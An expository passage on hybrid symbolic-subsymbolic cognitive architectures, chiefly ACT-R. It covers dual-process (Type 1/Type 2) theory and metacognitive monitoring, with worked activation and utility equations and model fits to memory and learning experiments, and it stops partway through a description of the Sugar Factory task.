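# Hybrid symbolic-subsymbolic cognitive architectures as models of dual-process thinking and metacognitive monitoring

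## Background: hybrid architectures, two kinds of thinking, and monitoring one's own mind

A cognitive architecture is a computational theory of the fixed structures of a mind: its memories, the channels between them and the procedure for choosing its next step. Researchers write the theory as a program, build models of particular tasks inside it, and compare the models' choices, errors and response times with those of people. An architecture is hybrid when it combines discrete symbols, such as facts and if-then rules, with continuous quantities, such as the strength of a memory or the weights of a neural network. Psychologists have used hybrid architectures to model quick thinking, laborious thinking, and people's sense of how well their own thinking is going.

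A person taking a short quiz may use both intuitive and deliberate thinking, and may also monitor her own memory. When she reads "2 + 2", she thinks intuitively, and the answer comes before she has tried to find it. No answer comes for 17 × 16, so she has to think deliberately. She works out 17 × 10, remembers the 170 while she works out 17 × 6, and adds 102 to get 272. Then she has to name the author of a novel she read years ago. She can't recall the name, but she feels sure that she knows it and is close to recalling it, so she keeps searching instead of leaving the line blank. Her feeling is an estimate of the state of her own memory. Psychologists call forming such estimates metacognitive monitoring, and she exercises metacognitive control when she keeps searching because of the feeling.

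### Symbols, quantities and two kinds of hybrid

A symbolic representation consists of discrete, structured items that a system can combine and match. For example, the fact that 7 × 8 = 56 has parts (two numbers, an operation, and a result), and a rule such as "to multiply by a two-digit number, start with the tens" applies to every two-digit number, including those the person has never multiplied by. Subsymbolic quantities have no propositional content of their own. If a program attaches the value 1.3 to the fact that 7 × 8 = 56, the value affects how easily the program can retrieve that fact but is not itself a claim about arithmetic.

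The reasons for combining rule-based programs with neural networks go back to a dispute between their builders in the 1980s. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, recount the problem as the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described it in 1991. High-level thought seems to follow rules, which draws theorists towards structured symbols. But systems built from hand-written rules were too rigid to perform as people do, and the variability of human performance draws theorists towards statistics. Sun, in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, notes that when neural networks were new, critics pointed to their difficulties with extrapolation, abstraction and explanation.

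Symbolic and subsymbolic components each give a theory of human thinking something the other lacks. Rules and facts provide the structure that lets a person who can multiply 17 by 16 also multiply 23 by 48. Numerical quantities allow for graded similarity, learning by small adjustments, and noise. A list of multiplication facts alone doesn't explain why a person may answer 54 to 7 × 8, which is wrong but close, and then get it right an hour later.

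"Hybrid" covers several designs, however, two of which matter here. ACT-R, which John R. Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, stores knowledge as symbolic facts and if-then rules. Each fact has a numerical activation that determines how likely the system is to retrieve it and how quickly. CLARION, which Ron Sun designed, runs neural networks alongside a symbolic component. The two parts hold partly the same content in different formats, and Sun hypothesizes that they perform better together than either would alone. Every retrieval in ACT-R, whether for a snap answer or a long calculation, involves both a symbolic fact and a subsymbolic number, so the distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic cannot also be the distinction between deliberate and intuitive thinking. In CLARION, the two distinctions closely match by design.

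### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

The two kinds of thinking have many names, of which "System 1" and "System 2" are the most familiar. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) gave up those labels, though Stanovich had introduced them, because they suggest exactly two systems. What people call System 1 is a mixed collection that includes some emotion regulation, implicit learning, specialised modules and associations so well practised that they are triggered automatically. Evans and Stanovich prefer to speak of types of processing, which they define by very few features.

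Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from higher-level control. It makes minimal demands on working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processing needs working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from one's beliefs. For example, a driver working out what would happen if a bridge were closed must imagine it closed without believing that it is. The other features usually listed for each type only tend to accompany it.

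| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (deliberate) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | autonomous; does not require working memory | requires working memory; cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Typical correlates | fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative, biased, independent of cognitive ability | slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, normatively correct, related to cognitive ability |

Two of the correlates, speed and correctness, do not always distinguish intuition from deliberation. Sun argues that intuition can sometimes be slow, and that in CLARION's simulations implicit processing is generally faster for skills but not for factual knowledge. Thompson and colleagues (2018) gave people problems in which statistical information competed with a stereotype, and found that among those with high cognitive capacity, the statistics interfered with judgements they were supposed to base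 on belief. For such people the probabilities may be the more intuitive cue, in which case some of their correct answers involve no deliberation.

The use of rules is also a poor marker of whether a process is Type 1 or Type 2. Evans and Stanovich accept that any automatic process a computer can model follows rules in some sense. They add that rules practised until they are automatic run as Type 1 processes. For example, a child who counts on her fingers to add 2 and 2 will simply know the answer a few years later. A modeller who wants to know which type a program models therefore has to look at how the program runs, and in particular at how much it must hold in working memory between steps.

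Researchers still dispute whether there are two types of thinking. Much of the argument concerns belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In three experiments from 1983, which Evans and Stanovich summarise, people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. When logic and belief conflicted, people often followed belief. They accepted 71% of the invalid but believable arguments (one concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes) and only 56% of the valid but unbelievable ones (some vitamin tablets are not nutritional). Critics such as Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer interpret this as a conflict between rules within a single process. In reply, Evans and Stanovich point to experiments in which people reasoned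 under time pressure or while holding other material in memory. Logical accuracy fell and belief bias rose. If the task had merely become harder, people would probably have guessed more, which would have reduced both accuracy and bias.

That is good evidence that working memory matters more to the logical answer than to the believable one, but it does not quite show that two different kinds of mechanism are at work. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argues that the model Evans and Stanovich favour, in which intuition supplies a default answer that deliberation may or may not revise, looks much like the single process they reject. For someone building an architecture, this is a practical choice between one mechanism with two uses and two separate mechanisms.

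Knowledge can also be explicit or implicit, depending on whether a person can report it. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes a typical demonstration in which people count the vowels in a list of words in a way that leaves them unable to recall or recognise the words afterwards. Yet if "reason" was on the list, they become more likely to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason". Their knowledge of the word is implicit, since it affects what they do although they cannot report it. Reportability is distinct from autonomy, because an autonomous process can produce an explicit result. For example, the quiz-taker's "4" comes to mind without her trying, and she can state it at once.

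The distinctions between intuitive and deliberate, implicit and explicit, and subsymbolic and symbolic processing need not line up, because format, demand on working memory and reportability are separate properties. In ACT-R, for example, whether processing is symbolic or subsymbolic does not track how much it demands of working memory. Gronchi and Perini openly assume that System 1 corresponds to subsymbolic processing and System 2 to symbolic processing. This assumption may serve well in engineering, but it needs evidence as a claim about people.

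### Monitoring and control

Research on metacognition, or thinking about thinking, owes much of its vocabulary to the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who in 1979 distinguished metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experience. Metacognitive knowledge is a person's beliefs about how minds work, including their own, such as the belief that they are bad with names. Metacognitive experience is what a person thinks or feels about a mental task while doing it, such as the feeling that a name is about to come to mind. Both can be mistaken, and each can exist without the other.

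Most later work adopts the framework in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides cognitive processes into two levels. The object-level does the ordinary work, such as searching for a name. The meta-level contains a model of the object-level's current activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops object-level activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The relationship is asymmetric because the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring and control are also logically independent. For example, a spy may be able to observe an organisation but not influence it.

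Monitoring takes several forms. Before studying, a student can judge how hard an item will be to learn (a judgement of difficulty). Later she can judge how likely she is to remember an item she can recall now (a judgement of learning), or how confident she is in an answer she has just given. A feeling of knowing is the sense, before or without recall, that an answer is in memory. People can form this feeling faster than they can produce the answer, as quiz show contestants do when they press the buzzer, so it cannot depend on having already found the answer. Judgements of difficulty, judgements of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, which Nelson and Narens take as a sign that they draw on somewhat different aspects of memory. A model that derived all three from one number would need a further explanation of why they diverge.

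None of these judgements is a fully accurate guide to the mind. In an experiment by Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio, people who were told to study each item until they were sure of getting it right on the coming test then recalled 49% of the items. Ease of processing is one source of such errors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* explains that people often remember correctly what they process fluently, but in hurried reasoning the fluency of a person's own response can create an illusion that it is right. Nelson and Narens accordingly treat introspective reports as an optician treats the image in a telescope under test, explaining both their accuracy and their distortions. They also insist that the distortions affect what people do. A student who wrongly feels that she has mastered a page, for example, will stop studying it.

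Computer scientists have adapted the scheme to artificial systems. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) call a cognitive system metacognitive if it uses models of itself in dealing with itself. They count anything from a structured description of the system's software components to statistics about its behaviour as a self-model. They also cite an earlier survey that found metacognition in only about a third of cognitive architectures. Their definition is sensible for a survey, but it is permissive, since a program can meet it without anything resembling the quiz-taker's feeling that the name is almost there.

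### Three claims about a successful model

A model of belief bias might accept the four kinds of argument at the human rates of 89, 56, 71 and 10%. Anyone can check that it reproduces the behaviour by comparing the two sets of numbers, but showing that people produce those rates in the same way requires much more. A program containing only the four percentages and a random number generator would match the averages equally well, and no one would take it for a theory of reasoning. Evans and Stanovich concede a version of this point when they agree with their critics that conflict between logic and belief reveals two sources of variation in people's answers but does not by itself reveal two processes. They therefore appeal to evidence from time pressure, memory load and brain imaging, which test how people arrive at their answers.

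The third claim is that the model is aware of its own states. This claim comes up especially with monitoring, because a program that estimates whether a fact is in its memory, and prints "I know this one" when the estimate is high, produces the same words a person uses to express a feeling. The match in words is again a match in behaviour. Even if the program made its estimate exactly as people do, we would still have to ask whether it is aware of anything, and the answer depends partly on what "aware" means.

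Block distinguishes two concepts of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when one tastes coffee or has a name on the tip of one's tongue. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes Block's formal wording, in which the content must be "poised" for those uses.

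The two concepts may still refer to the same thing in the brain, as "water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, leaves this possibility open. But evidence for access is not automatically evidence for experience, and an architecture is a theory of information processing. Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, think Block exaggerates the confusion among psychologists but agree that theories of this kind cannot fully explain phenomenal consciousness. For artificial systems, Nolte and colleagues cautiously use "metacognitive experience" only for representations that a system can inspect, which excludes felt experience. Higher-order awareness, the awareness of one's mental states as one's own, is a further concept, and higher-order theories of consciousness hold that it is what makes a state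 conscious.

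## How ACT-R joins rules to activation

ACT-R repeats a short cycle in which it compares its if-then rules with a few pieces of current information, chooses one rule, and carries out that rule's action. The choice of rule, like the retrieval of a fact, depends on numerical quantities. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, trace the architecture back to HAM, a 1973 simulation of human memory, and consider memory what it still models best. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, set out its fifth version. By 2018 ACT-R had reached version 7, with much the same memory equations but a different way of learning which rules work.

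### One cycle

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that each handle one kind of information. A visual module identifies objects, a manual module moves the hands, a declarative module retrieves facts, and a goal module keeps track of what the system is trying to do. Each module communicates through a buffer, which holds one chunk at a time. A chunk is a small structure of labelled slots and values, such as "person: lawyer, place: store". The production rules respond only to what is in the buffers. Anderson and colleagues compare this to the way people are aware of the fact they have just recalled, but not of everything else they know.

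ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial for modellers, follows the cycle through a memory experiment that Anderson published in 1974. People studied 26 sentences, such as "The lawyer is in the store", and then judged whether they had studied each test sentence. About half a second into a trial, the model has read both important words, and its goal buffer holds a chunk with "lawyer" and "store" in its slots. ACT-R then compares the conditions of all its rules with the buffers at once, and two rules match. One would try to retrieve a studied sentence about that person, and the other would try to retrieve one about that place. The two rules would normally compete, but the tutorial's program forces the choice to keep the demonstration simple.

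The chosen rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire. Its action sends a request to the declarative module, which searches many memories in parallel and, 254 milliseconds later, puts the matching sentence in the retrieval buffer. Because the buffers have changed, a different rule now matches. This rule requires the retrieved person and place to be the same as those in the goal, and it presses the "yes" key. The whole trial takes 1.084 seconds, during which nine rules fire one after another.

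The modules run in parallel, and each can do many things at once, but each buffer can hold only one chunk and only one rule can fire per cycle. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, contrasts this with Soar, an architecture he helped develop, which fires rules in parallel and sets no limit on the contents of working memory. Because ACT-R's buffers hold so little, its models often store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later. A model of someone multiplying 17 by 16 might have to store 170, the product of 17 and 10, and might then fail to retrieve it.

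ACT-R's limit of one rule per cycle can still allow people to do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. In a 1997 experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, which Anderson and colleagues discuss, people named the pitch of a tone aloud in 445 milliseconds on average, and pressed a key to show the position of a visual signal in 279. When they did both tasks together, the times were 456 and 283. In the ACT-R model, each task needs just one rule, and the tone takes longer to detect than the position, so the two rules are rarely needed in the same 50 milliseconds. If they were, one task would be delayed by up to 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry later found some interference even after long practice. They estimated that the worst-case delay was most likely 20 to 40 milliseconds, though their range included 50, and they argued against a central bottleneck. A delay that small is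 compatible with ACT-R's limit but is only weak evidence for it.

### The activation of a fact

Why did the lawyer sentence take 254 milliseconds to retrieve? The answer lies in its activation, which has several parts. The base level, B, depends on when the system has used the chunk before:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here n is the number of past uses, each t is the number of seconds since one of those uses, d is the rate of decay, and ln is the natural logarithm. Modellers usually set d to 0.5, so each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. A use one second ago contributes 1, a use four seconds ago contributes 0.5, and a use 100 seconds ago contributes 0.1. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then very slow. Some psychologists had proposed an exponential curve instead, in which a memory loses the same fraction of its strength every second.

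Two further equations turn total activation, A, into behaviour:

Probability of recall = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

Retrieval time = F × e^(−A)

The system can retrieve a chunk only if its activation exceeds the threshold τ. Activation fluctuates randomly, and s sets the size of the fluctuations. A chunk whose average activation is above the threshold can therefore sometimes be unavailable. F converts activation into retrieval time in seconds.

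Suppose the system used a fact 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago, and the current context does not affect the fact's activation. The three uses contribute 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032, and the logarithm of their sum is about −0.80. The table uses a threshold of −1, an s of 0.4 and an F of one second. The second row adds a use one second ago and keeps the other ages fixed. The third shows the same four uses an hour later. The two retrieval times are for activation at its average value.

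| Seconds since each use | Sum of contributions | B | Probability of recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10; 100; 1,000 | 0.448 | −0.80 | 0.62 | 2.2 s |
| 1; 10; 100; 1,000 | 1.448 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.69 s |
| 3,601; 3,610; 3,700; 4,600 | 0.064 | −2.74 | 0.01 | usually fails, after 2.7 s |

After one new use, the system is almost certain to retrieve the fact, and takes less than a third of the time. An hour later, it can almost never retrieve it. The times in the table are long because they assume a round figure of one second for F. Anderson and colleagues report that F is generally close to 0.35 × e^τ, which here would be 0.13 seconds. The two retrievals would then take 0.29 and 0.09 seconds.

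The 2.7 seconds in the last row is F × e^(−τ), the time ACT-R takes to report a retrieval failure. This time is the same however weak the memory is. Dimov (2019), in *A Familiarity-dependent Retrieval Threshold in ACT-R*, points out that people, by contrast, are slowest to say "no" when a memory is close to the threshold, and become faster as it gets weaker. He proposes a higher threshold for unfamiliar items, so that the system reports failure sooner.

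### Context, similarity and error

A fact is also easier to recall when something in the current situation points to it. The full equation adds terms for context, imperfect matches and noise:

A = B + Σ(W × S) + Σ(P × M) + ε

The first sum runs over the items in the current goal, such as "lawyer" and "store". W is the attention each item receives, and in the tutorial's model each of the two items gets half. S is the strength of association between the item and the fact. It falls as the item appears in more facts, according to the formula S = S_max − ln(fan), where S_max is the greatest possible strength and the fan is the number of chunks associated with the item. ε (epsilon) is random noise.

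In the tutorial's model, S_max is 1.6 and the base level of every studied sentence is zero. The lawyer and the store each appear in one studied sentence. The formula also counts the item itself, so each has a fan of 2 and a strength of 1.6 − ln 2, or 0.907. Each source contributes half its strength, giving the sentence an activation of 0.907. With F set to 0.63 seconds, retrieval takes 0.254 seconds. The hippie appears in three sentences and the bank in two, so "The hippie is in the bank" has an activation of 0.358 and takes 0.441 seconds to retrieve.

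People also slow down when they have learned more facts about the same person or place, which psychologists call the fan effect. Participants in Anderson's experiment averaged 1.111 seconds for sentences like the lawyer's and 1.222 for sentences like the hippie's. The model's times are 1.084 and 1.271, so it reproduces the slowdown but overestimates its size. Across all conditions, its times correlate at 0.864 with the human times, after the modellers adjusted S_max and F to fit.

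The second sum in the equation lets ACT-R retrieve a chunk that does not exactly match the request. M is the similarity between a value in the request and the corresponding value in the chunk. By default it is 0 for identical values and −1 for different ones, but a modeller can choose a number in between for values that resemble each other. P is the weight given to mismatches.

The ACT-R tutorial demonstrates the effect with a model that recalls the digits 1 to 9 in groups of three. On one run, the model was retrieving the second digit of the middle group, which is 5. Noise had lowered the activation of 5 to −0.241. The 6 was in the wrong position, which lowered its activation by 0.5, but noise raised it by 0.465, leaving it at −0.035. This was higher than the activation of 5, so the model recalled 6. Later in the run, the activation of 9 fell to −0.594, below the threshold of −0.5, and the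 model recalled nothing.

Partial matching can explain why someone might answer 54 to 7 × 8. The tutorial applies it to Siegler and Shrager's data on four-year-olds' addition. Asked for 2 + 3, the children said 5 45% of the time and 4 25% of the time. The ACT-R model produced 5 on 55% of trials and 4 on 34%. For 3 + 3, however, the children said 4 more than twice as often as 5 (21% against 9%), while the model hardly ever produced 4. This discrepancy isn't apparent from the overall correlation of 0.976. Similarity between numbers seems to account for many of the children's near misses but not all of them.

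### Activation as the odds that a fact will be needed

Anderson derived the form of these equations from theory, using a method he calls rational analysis, in which one identifies the task a mental process performs and then works out the best solution. When many mechanisms could explain the same behaviour, assuming that people are well adapted to their environment rules some of them out. For memory, the best solution is to keep the information a person is most likely to need the most available.

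Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, tested this idea with data from the environment: the New York Times, parents' speech to children, and email. They calculated how the chance that an item would appear again depended on its past appearances. The chance varied with the frequency, recency and pattern of those appearances in the same way that human memory does. For example, a name in the news yesterday is more likely to be in the news today than one last mentioned a month ago. According to Anderson and colleagues, the base-level equation describes the log odds that an item will recur, so they assumed that activation would track those odds.

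Taken literally, this means that the sum of 0.448 in the worked example represents odds of 0.448 to 1 that the system will need the fact, or a probability of 31%. A further use one second ago raises the probability to 59%. The probabilities of recall are different (62% and 97%) because recall also depends on the threshold and the noise. A threshold of −1 corresponds to odds of 0.37 to 1, so the system seldom retrieves facts with lower odds of being needed.

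The context term has a similar interpretation. *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (Brasoveanu, 2015) gives the strength of association as approximately the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of needing fact i when item j is present to the probability of needing it in general. If j belongs to four facts and each is equally likely to be the one needed, the first probability is one in four, and its logarithm is −ln 4, which is the source of the −ln(fan) term. S_max stands for the rest of the ratio, which is the same for all the facts if they are equally likely to be needed in general. Adding such logarithms to the base level is roughly how Bayes' rule combines evidence, although a strict calculation would not halve each item's contribution just because there are two items.

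Whitehill (2013) is not convinced by the derivation. In *Understanding ACT-R*, he complains that the literature uses the term "log odds" without proving that the quantity it describes equals the log odds. He also finds two definitions of activation in Anderson's 1993 book. One is the log odds that a chunk will match a rule that fires. The other is the log odds that it will match at least one rule, whether or not that rule fires. The second event is more common, since several rules may match when only one can fire.

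The way modellers set activation partly supports his complaint. In the tutorial's model of the sentence experiment, the chunks for word meanings have a base level of 10 so that the model never fails to retrieve them. If base levels were log odds, the model would be 22,000 times as likely to need the meaning of "lawyer" at any moment as not to need it. The studied sentences, with a base level of zero, would each have an even chance of being needed. Nobody intends these numbers as estimates. The rational analysis gives a good reason for the shape of the forgetting curve and for the fan effect, but the activation in a particular model may be a setting its builder chose to make the model work.

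### Choosing between rules

Rules have a number of their own, called utility. Whether a rule matches the buffers is a symbolic question with a yes or no answer, but when several rules match, ACT-R chooses the one whose utility is highest at that moment. In version 5, the utility of a rule is

U = pG − C

where p is the estimated probability that choosing the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. Suppose that a child can answer 6 + 7 either by trying to remember the sum, which costs 1 and works 60% of the time, or by counting, which costs 8 and works 95% of the time. If the answer is worth 20, both rules have a utility of 11. If it is worth 40, counting wins by 30 to 23.

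Utilities are noisy, as activations are, so ACT-R doesn't always choose the rule with the highest utility. The probability of choosing rule i is e^(Uᵢ/t) divided by the sum of the same expression for all matching rules. The constant t sets the amount of noise, and Anderson and colleagues typically use about 0.5. With less noise, the system would choose the best rule more consistently but would have fewer chances to detect that another had become better.

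ACT-R learns p by counting. If a rule has led to m successes and n failures, then

p = (θV + m) / (V + m + n)

where θ (theta) is the starting estimate and V is the weight it carries against experience. Without a starting estimate, a rule that failed on its first trial would have a p of zero.

Anderson and colleagues applied this to a 1964 experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit on 90% of trials and the other on 10%. The model has one rule for each button, with equal costs, a θ of 0.5 and a V of 2. At first it chooses each button half the time. One success raises a rule's p from 0.5 to 0.67 and the probability of choosing it again to 0.59. After much experience, the two estimates would approach 0.9 and 0.1, and the model would choose the more likely button 86% of the time.

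Always choosing the likelier button would be right on 90% of trials, compared with about 79% for the model. But people in many such tasks also choose an option about as often as it is correct, which psychologists call probability matching. The model's 86% figure depends on the ratio of G to t, which Anderson and colleagues estimated from the data, so the model is better evidence for gradual, noisy learning than for that exact number.

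Later versions of ACT-R learn utilities from rewards. As Laird describes it, when a reward arrives, the system updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward, using a form of temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique. A rule that fired early in a successful sequence can therefore gain utility from a reward that came several steps later.

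### Turning two rules into one

Changes in utility affect only the rules that a system already has. ACT-R builds new ones by production compilation, which combines two rules that fire in succession into a single rule with the same effect. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a person who has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". At first the model needs two rules:

1. If the task is to recall a word's partner and the model is attending to a word, retrieve its partner.
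2. If memory has returned a partner, type it.

Between the two, the declarative module has to find the chunk that links "vanilla" to 7. Compilation puts the retrieved answer into a new rule: if the task is to recall a word's partner and the word is "vanilla", type 7. The new rule works only for "vanilla", but it needs no retrieval. If finding the chunk took 0.69 seconds, the new rule would cut the time between the word and the typing command from 0.79 seconds to 0.05. The threshold, the noise and the fan of "vanilla" would no longer matter. Evans and Stanovich would count the use of a rule practised to this point as Type 1 processing.

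ACT-R brings new rules into use gradually. In version 5, the starting estimate of success for a newly compiled rule is zero, so the system won't choose it. Each time the same two parent rules fire and the system recreates the new rule, its estimate moves 5% of the remaining distance towards that of the first parent. It takes 14 repetitions to get about halfway and 45 to get 90% of the way. Soar, by contrast, can use a new rule at once, but Laird reports that modellers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to change it so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

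Some pairs of rules cannot be combined. If one rule triggers the visual module to read a word and the next responds to that word, a compiled rule would have to respond before the model had seen the word. Anderson and colleagues remark that the system would then be hallucinating the word. Practice can therefore remove internal steps but not the need for perceptual input.

They tested the mechanism on a simulated naval radar task, in which 16 people identified aircraft in 20 six-minute scenarios over two days. People identified an average of 12.1 of the 32 identifiable aircraft in the first scenario and 30.4 in the last. The model began with a list of instructions in declarative memory and general rules for following them. At first, before it pressed the key to save an identification, it retrieved the relevant instructions, failed to remember where "save" was on the menu, and searched the screen,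 which took 1.738 seconds in total. By the end of training, compiled rules led directly to the keypress, and the interval was 0.300 seconds.

The model's times for the five parts of the task followed the human learning curves well, though not perfectly. Anderson and colleagues estimated only two parameters from the data, the retrieval threshold and the time needed to understand a word. However, they helped the model by giving it the instructions in a restricted language written for it, and a perfect memory of them from the start. They concede that the participants' memory of the instructions was not quite perfect at the start.

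### What the symbols contribute

Numbers determine much of what ACT-R does, but Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere hold that the symbolic level provides the essential structure of cognition and that the numbers tune it to experience. Some builders of neural networks, including Smolensky, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, have instead described symbolic rules as a rough approximation to the numerical processes underneath.

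Within ACT-R they are clearly right. The fan of "hippie" is the number of chunks that contain it, so the context term would be undefined without chunks. Utility values must likewise be attached to rules. Adjusting activation could not make the model answer "yes" to the lawyer sentence without a rule that compares the retrieved person and place with those in the sentence.

"Subsymbolic" can describe either the numbers ACT-R attaches to its symbols, such as activation and utility, or the processes that implement symbols, as the connections in a neural network might. Because of this ambiguity, Laird avoids the word for ACT-R's numbers and calls them metadata, meaning data about other data. Having such numbers in the model doesn't imply that the brain works as ACT-R does. The dispute with Smolensky is about what implements symbols, which ACT-R leaves largely open. Anderson and Lebiere had built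 a version of ACT-R out of neural networks, in which a chunk was a pattern of connections.

Laird also describes a "wall" between a system's data and its metadata. Rules can test a chunk in a buffer, but they cannot read its activation or their own utility. Anderson and colleagues use a similar boundary to distinguish explicit from implicit memory. Explicit memories are chunks the system can retrieve and inspect, while implicit effects come from the activation that makes some chunks more available than others. A modeller therefore cannot write a rule such as "if the activation of this fact is below zero, say that you are unsure". Rules can detect only whether a retrieval succeeded and, by monitoring the system's own behaviour, how long it took.

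## Intuition and deliberation as two uses of one system

In ACT-R, intuition and deliberation use the same rules, buffers and memory. A person can answer 2 + 2 with one retrieval. Most people have no stored answer to 17 × 16, so they have to retrieve several smaller facts and keep partial results available until they can combine them. *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (Conway-Smith and West, 2023) uses these two problems to argue that deliberate thinking feels effortful because more rules have to fire to move information through a small working memory.

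### Counting the steps

The smallest model of 2 + 2 has two rules. One requests an addition fact containing 2 and 2, and the other outputs the answer once memory returns "2 + 2 = 4". For 17 × 16, a modeller could follow the quiz-taker's method, as in the table below. Suppose the model has rules for multiplying by ten and for adding zero, so those steps need no retrieval. Each retrieval it does make takes two rule firings, one to request the item and one to use it.

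| Step | Rule firings | Retrievals |
|---|---|---|
| Split 16 into 10 and 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 × 10 = 170 | 1 | 0 |
| Put 170 aside and start on 17 × 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 × 6 = 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 + 42 = 102 | 3 | 1 |
| Bring back 170 | 2 | 1 |
| 170 + 102 = 272 | 4 | 1 |
| Say the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

At 50 milliseconds per firing and an assumed 300 per retrieval, the model would take 2.0 seconds to solve 17 × 16 and 0.4 seconds to solve 2 + 2. Most people would need much longer than two seconds for the harder problem, partly because they lose their place, and a serious model would have to simulate that too.

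The model is most likely to lose the 170, because it has encountered 170 as a partial result only once, whereas it has used "7 × 6 = 42" for years. With the threshold, noise and decay rate of the earlier worked example, and no help from context, its chance of retrieving the 170 is 92% after one second, 68% after four seconds and 41% after ten. Delays therefore make an error more likely, though they have little effect on 2 + 2, which has no partial result to lose.

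ACT-R selects the rule that requests 7 × 6 in the same way as the rule that requests 2 + 2, with no separate reasoning module for the harder problem. Each step of the deliberate calculation is as automatic as the intuitive answer. The calculation is deliberate because it takes several steps and the model has to keep information between them.

### How practice shortens a task

If someone asked you 17 × 16 every morning, you would soon remember the answer instead of calculating it. ACT-R stores the result of a finished problem as a chunk, so the model could later retrieve "17 × 16 = 272" with two rule firings instead of 16. With still more practice, production compilation could build a rule that gives 272 without any retrieval, though neither shortcut would help with a different problem such as 17 × 18.

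In *ACT-R Symposium*, Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen modelled a change of this kind in an experiment that Anderson and Jon Fincham published in 1994. People memorised eight facts about sports, for example that hockey was played on Saturday at 3 and then on Monday at 1. The experimenters then told them that each fact was a rule, so the second hockey game always came two days later and two hours earlier than the first. Given the day and time of one game, people had to work out the other. They took about 35 seconds on the first few trials and about seven by the third session.

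The model can answer in four ways. At first it usually works by analogy, recalling the memorised example, working out how the two games in it are related, and applying the same relation to the new game. Later it may recall and apply a summary such as "hockey, day +2". It may also acquire a rule that fills in the day for hockey directly, or recall its answer to the same question on an earlier trial. Analogy takes many steps, while a specialised rule or a recalled answer takes very few.

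Over the first three days, the model's response times matched the human ones closely (R² = 0.94). Many of the recalled answers had decayed by the second morning, so the model then relied more on rules, which were fewer and had each received more practice.

During those three days, people practised only four of the eight sports, each in only one direction. On the fourth day, they answered questions about all eight in both directions.

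| Fourth-day questions | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Practised sport, practised direction | 8.9 s | 8.4 s |
| Practised sport, reverse direction | 10.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Unpractised sport | 13 s | 16 s |

The model gets the order right, but it underestimates the time added by reversing a question (0.9 seconds against 2.0) and overestimates the time added by an unfamiliar sport. Nine seconds is also long for an intuitive response, though some of that time is presumably spent reading the question and entering the answer. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that a task becomes faster than that it becomes intuitive. It does support one part of the single-system account, since the same person may recall an answer on one trial and work it out on the next, and one program can do both.

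In the version of ACT-R that Lebiere and colleagues used, the model had to build new rules deliberately. Production compilation later made this automatic.

### Why the quantities are not the intuitive part

*Implicit and explicit learning in a hybrid architecture of cognition* (Lebiere and Wallach, 1999) may seem to support Gronchi and Perini's assumption that intuition is subsymbolic and deliberation symbolic. Lebiere and Wallach explain explicit learning in ACT-R as acquiring new symbolic knowledge, and implicit learning as statistically adjusting the quantities attached to that knowledge. For example, storing "17 × 16 = 272" for the first time would be explicit learning, and the person could report the new fact. Each later use would raise the fact's activation, which nobody can report.

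But Lebiere and Wallach's distinction concerns learning. It does not apply to thinking, because both sums use symbols and quantities throughout. If anything, the deliberate sum involves more subsymbolic processing than the intuitive one, because it requires more retrievals and more choices of rule.

Thomson, Lebiere and colleagues (2015) argue in *A general instance-based learning framework for studying intuitive decision-making* that each retrieval in ACT-R has both an explicit part (the fact) and an implicit part (the activations that selected it). They therefore call it a misconception that rules are the implicit part of ACT-R and facts the explicit part.

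Even for learning, the line between new symbols and adjusted quantities is hard to hold. One standard test of implicit learning is the Sugar Factory, a simulation that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent introduced in 1984. People choose the number of workers in an imaginary factory and try to produce 9,000 tons of sugar. In thousands of tons, the output follows the equation

output = 2 × (workers in hundreds) − previous output

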